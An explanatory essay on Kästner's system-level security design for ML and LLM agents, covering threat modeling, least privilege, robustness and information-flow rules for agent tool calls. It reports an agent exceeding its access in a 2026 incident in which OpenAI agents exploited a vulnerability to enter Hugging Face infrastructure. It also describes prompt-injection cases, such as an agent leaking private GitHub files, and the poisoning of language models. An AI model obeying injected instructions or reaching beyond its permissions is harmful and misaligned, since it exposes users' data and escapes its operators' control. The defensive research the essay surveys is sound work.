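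The recorded decisions become requirements for the fifth stage, when developers build and test the defenses. For the upload connection, a tester could try to post under another user's name, send an enormous image, and check that the site's reply contains no confidence score.

Red teaming complements these tests of planned defenses by looking for ones the developers forgot. A red team is a group of people with security knowledge who attack a system and report what they find. They may hack it, deceive its staff or try to enter the building. On the image site, they might make violent pictures that the classifier misses or demonstrate a poisoning attack. Kästner warns against using red teaming as a substitute for careful design, and complains that people in machine learning now use the term for all kinds of quality assurance.

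### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Some attacks will succeed despite all this, so Kästner also teaches design principles that limit the damage. Developers should start by reducing the attack surface. The image site can restrict uploads to well-known image formats and keep its moderation service off the public internet. It cannot remove the upload feature or the report button, which attackers can also use, because the product needs them.

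Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs for its task. The moderation component has to read new posts and some information about the users who wrote them, but not their phone numbers or payment data. It has to flag posts, but it does not need permission to change or delete them. If text hidden in an image causes the language model to request that a post be deleted, the database rejects the request, though the attacker can still cause a post to be wrongly flagged.

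How much this helps depends on what happens to flagged posts. If a person reviews them, a wrong flag wastes a few minutes. If another program automatically deletes them, the attacker can still get posts deleted by causing false flags, and the developers have only moved the permission to delete posts to a different component. Kästner recognizes this danger, noting that the components acting on a model's predictions may have powerful permissions.

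Isolation means keeping components apart and restricting how they communicate. The moderation component should not run on the server that handles logins, because an attacker who took it over could also steal passwords. The 2025 lecture illustrates this with a 2011 study by Checkoway and colleagues, who put malicious code in an MP3 file and burned it onto a CD. When someone played the CD in a car, the code could send commands to the brakes, engine and locks, because these shared an internal network with the stereo. The lecturers blame excessive privilege and a lack of isolation. A better check of music files would also have helped, but malicious code in any file that passed the check could still have reached the brakes.

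A zero-trust architecture applies these principles between all components of a system. Each component must prove its identity to the others and treat their input as untrusted. For the image site, this means the program receiving the language model's answer should accept only "yes" or "no".

Kästner acknowledges that these principles have drawbacks. Developers have to configure detailed permissions and manage many cryptographic keys, communication between separated components is slower, and an expired key can cause an outage. Many teams compromise by putting several components in one "trust zone". Machine learning makes the principles harder to apply in some parts of a system. The service that runs a model is easy to isolate, but a training pipeline may need to read data from across the company, and data scientists often explore large collections without knowing in advance what they will need.

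Monitoring gives developers a chance to stop an attack that has already begun. An attacker who takes over the moderation component may need time to reach the credit card data, and may start unfamiliar programs or contact new addresses along the way. A sudden change in the share of images the classifier flags is another warning sign, though a poisoning attack aimed at one photo would not noticeably change that share.

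Monitoring systems need maintenance too. During the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, an intrusion detection system was inactive because a certificate had expired. Kästner writes that it would otherwise have detected the breach very early from the unusual outgoing traffic. Many monitoring tools also use machine learning, so attackers can try to fool them.

### Threat-modeling methods for machine learning

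Several methods fill gaps in STRIDE. Marshall and colleagues' guidance for Microsoft contains questions that would have exposed the problem with user reports, such as who can contribute to the training data and how developers would know if someone had poisoned it. It also matches attacks on models to familiar ones, which helps security engineers who know little about machine learning. For example, it compares targeted poisoning, which it rates critical, to an attacker installing a hidden program on a computer.

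Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* still refers readers to the 2019 guidance but adds prompts, memory, tools and points of human approval to the diagram. It also acknowledges drawbacks similar to those Kästner names, including added complexity, slower responses and the work of reviewing logs.

McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and listed 78 risks. Their top ten includes manipulating systems that keep learning while in use, which is close to what happens with the report button. It also includes engineering mistakes that involve no attacker, such as results that nobody can reproduce. Kästner assigns a shorter article by McGraw on the ten main risks with his lecture.

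A *Threat Model Thursday* review on the Shostack + Friends Blog calls the Berryville work "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool" and notes that some of its 78 risks overlap. Developers could use it as a reference after working through STRIDE, but it would be an unwieldy checklist for a meeting.

Mauri and Damiani begin with the data instead. They list the kinds of data that a machine-learning project produces, decide which security properties each kind must keep, and derive the STRIDE threats from those properties. In their energy example, devices at power stations sign their measurements, which prevents outsiders from inserting false ones. The signatures do not stop anyone from switching the labels, which the company adds later. The image site has a similar weakness, because users who log in can still submit false reports. A different framework with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (2026),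 widens the definition of "tampering" to include statistical contamination of training data.

There is little evidence on how many threats these methods find. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a healthcare system and found 18 threats to its machine-learning parts. Eight were attacks on learning or models, and ten were conventional, such as intercepting patient data. This fits Kästner's view that developers should not concentrate on the model alone. Four experts agreed that the threats were relevant but named others that the analysis had left out, including insiders and backdoors. No complete list of the system's threats exists, so nobody can calculate what share the researchers found.

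Jaal and Bahsi also show that the results depend on how analysts draw the model. An earlier study drew the model as an external entity, like a user. Under STRIDE's usual rules, only spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities, so nothing prompted the analysts to consider that someone might alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi drew the storage for the trained models as a data store, which brings both threats into the analysis.

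Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2026. They applied three methods designed for AI systems to the company's reporting software, which uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten common risks in language-model applications from the security organization OWASP, nine of which were relevant to the software. Two methods covered four of the nine risks, including prompt injection and poisoning. The third, based on STRIDE, covered three and missed prompt injection.

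The study covers a single system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which risks. Seven of the company's developers gave the best ratings to the only method with software support, but they had read a report on the results and had not tried the methods.

None of the three methods identified "excessive agency", which means giving a language model more power to act than is safe. Least privilege addresses this risk, and developers can apply it to every component even if they missed the risk during threat modeling.

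## Why he designs around the model instead of relying on hardening it

Kästner regards hardening a model as useful but secondary. His reasons come from safety engineering, where people have long built safe machines from parts that sometimes fail.

### Robustness, reliability and safety

A reliable component rarely makes mistakes, while a safe system rarely causes harm. In *Safety*, Kästner illustrates the difference with safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank that stores flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas before the pressure gets too high can make the tank safe even with thinner walls.

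Hardening a model is like thickening the walls. Much of the research on it aims for robustness, which Kästner writes as a formula:

∀x, x′. d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is a distance the developers choose. The formula requires the model to make the same prediction for any two inputs less than ε apart.

No useful model can satisfy this for every pair of inputs. Someone could turn a violent picture into a harmless one through a long series of edits, each smaller than ε. If no single edit may change the prediction, the last picture must get the same label as the first. Researchers therefore usually measure robustness around particular inputs. The invented filter from the discussion of evasion blocks an image if 2a + b − 3 is positive. It gave a violent picture with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8 a score of 0.2. If an attacker can lower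 a and b by up to 0.06 each, the score falls by at most 0.18 and the filter still blocks the picture. The same change could push a violent picture with a score of 0.1 below zero, and the filter would then let it through.

The result also depends on how developers measure distance. Rotating a picture slightly can change nearly every pixel, so the new version may be much further than ε from the original even though people see the same scene. Kästner asks, "Robust against what?" An attacker can choose a change that the developers did not consider. A robust prediction can also be wrong. If a violent picture has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, it scores −1.5, and the filter will let through every slightly edited version of it.

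Robustness can still help as part of a larger design. Software can check whether each prediction is robust and send doubtful images to a person. But such a check often takes as much computation as several thousand predictions, so checking a million new images a day would take as much as several billion predictions.

*Safety* refers readers to a longer version of the argument, Kästner's 2021 blog post "Why Robustness is not Enough for Safety and Security in Machine Learning". As the title indicates, he applies it to security as well. The comparison with the tank is less exact for security, because attackers, unlike gas, look for ways around safeguards. If they cannot fool the model, they may try to get around the query limit or deceive the human reviewers. But the model's reliability also helps even less against attackers, who can keep trying until they find one of its remaining mistakes.

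### The cycle of attacks and defenses

Kästner also points to the record of hardening so far, which *Security and Privacy* describes as an arms race in which researchers publish an attack, others publish a defense, and others break that defense. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever be able to give broad security guarantees for a model alone. This prediction is based on that record and on models' lack of exact specifications, and a better kind of model could in principle prove it wrong.

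*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui et al., 2020) cites four papers in which researchers defeated defenses that had scored well on benchmarks. The researchers knew how the defenses worked and adapted their attacks to them, whereas a benchmark tests a defense against attackers with fixed abilities.

The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, also had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Many of the vulnerabilities they found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next would act on it. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this error. Attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew everything about the software and the model. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop answering after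 several suspicious inputs.

They also recommend leaving a model unchanged and guarding it with separate defenses, which developers can update faster. Replacing a model can be slow because other software depends on its outputs. Their advice supports Kästner's approach, but the researchers do not name the products or count the vulnerabilities, so readers cannot tell how common each problem was. They also found that the methods for keeping invalid inputs away from models were less robust than the models. A separate defense may be no improvement if it is also a model.

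### When hardening is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reach a conclusion close to Kästner's by comparing costs. They let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost to hardening. In their equation, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, hardening breaks even when z = A × p.

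If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

However, if a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the same equation allows a much larger loss, about 8.7 percentage points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in damage can be even greater, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country from which nobody can recover it. The equation is therefore more useful for judging a particular product than for supporting their advice that most companies should not build robust models.

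Some of their judgments about which attacks are likely have not held up well. They consider poisoning unrealistic in most cases and ask why a thief would copy a model instead of building one. Souly and colleagues have since poisoned language models with 250 documents, and Anthropic has accused competitors of copying its model through millions of exchanges. But hardening a model against adversarial examples would not have stopped either attack, so these cases do not weaken the argument for system-level defenses.

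### When the model's decision is the protection

Least privilege can prevent a fooled language model from deleting accounts, but it doesn't help when the attacker needs only a wrong prediction to succeed. If the classifier labels a violent picture harmless, the picture appears on the image-sharing site. If a face-recognition model alone controls the login, an impostor gets into the account when the model misidentifies them. Kästner names moderation and biometric login as cases where evasion is particularly relevant to security.

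Kästner partly explains this approach in *Security and Privacy*, where he lists adversarial training, better training data and robustness checks alongside defenses such as query limits, so hardening remains one layer of protection. He also considers it a design flaw to rely on a model for a critical security task, which suggests that developers should add a second safeguard or give the decision to something else.

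Designing around the model is easier for logins than for moderation. Raff and colleagues discuss a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. The attackers obtained $77 million with stolen photos and deepfakes. The researchers suggest issuing cryptographic keys in person, which would have protected the office even if the model had failed. A moderation system has no equivalent of a key, because someone or something has to judge the picture. Human moderators cannot keep up, and user reports can only shorten the time a violent picture stays online. In moderation, a more robust classifier may well prevent more harm than stricter permissions.

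The same paper describes a similar attack on the antivirus product Cylance. Outsiders took the product apart, found text it associated with approved programs, and added it to malicious files so the detector would pass them. Anyone can buy antivirus software and study it at home, so query limits would not have helped. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only viable defenses. They also recommend it for high-risk models at governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

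General improvements in models can help too. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues, including Kästner, tested agents on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current agents may do better. But these figures do not measure how often an agent would fail against someone who kept looking for a weakness. The researchers argue that a company handling patient data or irreversible payments needs to know whether certain actions are impossible, which an average cannot establish.

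### Enforcing rules on an agent

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Kästner and his co-authors propose a way to make some actions impossible. They cite a GitHub case in which injected instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents in a public part of the site. Reading files and publishing text can each be harmless, so checking each tool separately could miss a leak that comes from doing one after the other.

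In their main example, a calendar agent leaks private information without any attacker being involved. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon, which conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., the user agrees, and the agent reveals the medical appointment in its email to colleagues. A second model could check outgoing emails, but it might not recognize that the appointment's title is sensitive.

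The researchers start with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method that looks for harm caused by interactions between parts of a system. Developers first list the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a possible loss. The developers then work out which actions of the agent could cause each loss and turn the important ones into requirements. The calendar agent, for example, must not reveal private information in emails without the user's permission and must promptly tell attendees about changes.

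Software cannot enforce a rule about "private information" until someone defines the term. The paper's more precise rule is that all details of an event must be kept from people who are not attending it. Software can enforce that rule without interpreting the term "STD." This approach, called information-flow control, labels data and enforces rules about where data with each label may go. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool connected through MCP to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far its output can be trusted. A program outside the agent would apply four kinds of rules to these labels to check each tool call before running it.

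| Rule | What it does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Rejects an action | Sending private data by email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | Emailing every attendee after changing an event |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking the user | Sending the first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user before acting | Including private information in an email |

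These rules can conflict. The most cautious policy in the paper blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list the events to find the scheduling conflict, so it could no longer send the notices that the mustlist requires. Under the paper's rule, information derived from private data is also private. Taken literally, this includes the meeting's new time, since the agent chose 3 p.m. because of the medical appointment. Someone, presumably the user, has to permit the agent to tell Bob the new time.

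The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Its analyzer tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, while harmless sequences such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying its attendees remained possible. The proof covers only a small model of the system and sequences within the set length. It also assumes that the labels are correct and the agent cannot bypass the checks. The work is a five-page vision paper, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept an agent's tool calls.

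The paper is more skeptical of detectors than Kästner's book. In June 2024, the book's chapter *Security and Privacy* described better detection as the current focus of work against prompt injection. Doshi and colleagues write that detectors improve reliability, but that "a persistent attacker may only need one successful attempt". The change is smaller than this suggests, because the chapter was describing the field's work and already warned that language interfaces able to take actions should probably never receive input that an attacker could influence. In 2026, Kästner and his colleagues were looking for ways to let agents use such input safely.

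### What the rules cost in completed tasks

The follow-up study by Hong and colleagues suggests that many useful rules are simpler than information-flow control. They examined 126 requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medical records, and judged that fixed rules in ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Only five of the 93 needed information-flow control or rules about the order of actions. Most of the others needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

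When the requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents violated enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Fixed rules eliminated a large class of these violations. The agents still completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because they could learn from a rejected action what went wrong and try something else. Language models generated the medical requirements, though, so these may differ from what a hospital would demand. Fixed rules could not enforce some requirements, such as never inventing information, and the researchers still recommend model-based checks for those.

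Information-flow control can reduce an agent's usefulness much more. *SPA* (2026) measured its effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. In the configuration that completed the most tasks, enforcing the labels reduced completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of the runs stopped because a plan broke a rule, typically by passing untrusted data to a sensitive tool. Paying an emailed invoice would require this, since the account number comes from the email. Enforcing the labels stopped all 949 attacks, but only four had succeeded without them, all in banking. For most products, this would be a poor trade, though a bank might accept it for large payments.

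Better designs can recover some of the lost tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that hides untrusted data from the main model until it is needed. A second model without access to tools can then extract specific facts from that data in a fixed format. With its rules enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, or 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, the added complexity reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

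*APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a rule blocks an action. It achieved 64.2% to 91% utility, with no successful attacks observed in 1,320 protected runs. Those tests used different tasks from AgentDojo, so the figures do not show that it is better than FIDES.

Simpler kinds of rules can also reduce task success if they are strict. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the strictest of five sets of rules prevented 68.1% of violations but reduced task success from 35.6% to 6.7%. This differs sharply from the result from Hong and colleagues. A rule that rejects only clearly wrong actions may not reduce task success at all, but a broad rule also rejects many harmless actions.

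Rules based on labels tend to become broader over time, because once an agent has read something confidential, everything it writes may inherit the label. This is known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, but it could also add many connections to monitor. Going from five fully connected agents to 20 raises the number of connections from 10 to 190. No arrangement prevented label creep entirely, so the researchers call for safe ways to remove labels. The simulation used no language models and counted tool calls affected by sensitive labels, so it does not measure how many real tasks would fail.

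### Agents with a narrow task and agents with a broad one

Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task, because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do almost anything. This excludes many agents people now use, including Claude Code and ChatGPT's agent mode. Existing benchmarks reflect the difficulty. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated verifiable rules for the agent's behavior across tasks, while five of the 25 for domain-specific agents did.

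The restriction is reasonable for a company that wants an agent to reschedule meetings or change airline bookings. If its staff use a general-purpose agent for the same work, the company has no comparable guarantees. A developer could still set some rules for such an agent. Forbidding it to publish anything after it reads a private repository would have blocked the GitHub leak, but it would also stop a programmer from using the agent to publish private code on purpose, unless the programmer could approve an exception.

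General-purpose agents can also cause harm that no attacker intended. Gregory and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents took unintended actions and exploited a vulnerability to get into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people intend. In *Safety*, written in 2024, Kästner treats it as largely a matter of specifying the right requirements. He thinks alignment is not usually a serious safety concern for the products his book covers, but could become much more important, and possibly an existential risk, if anyone develops artificial general intelligence.
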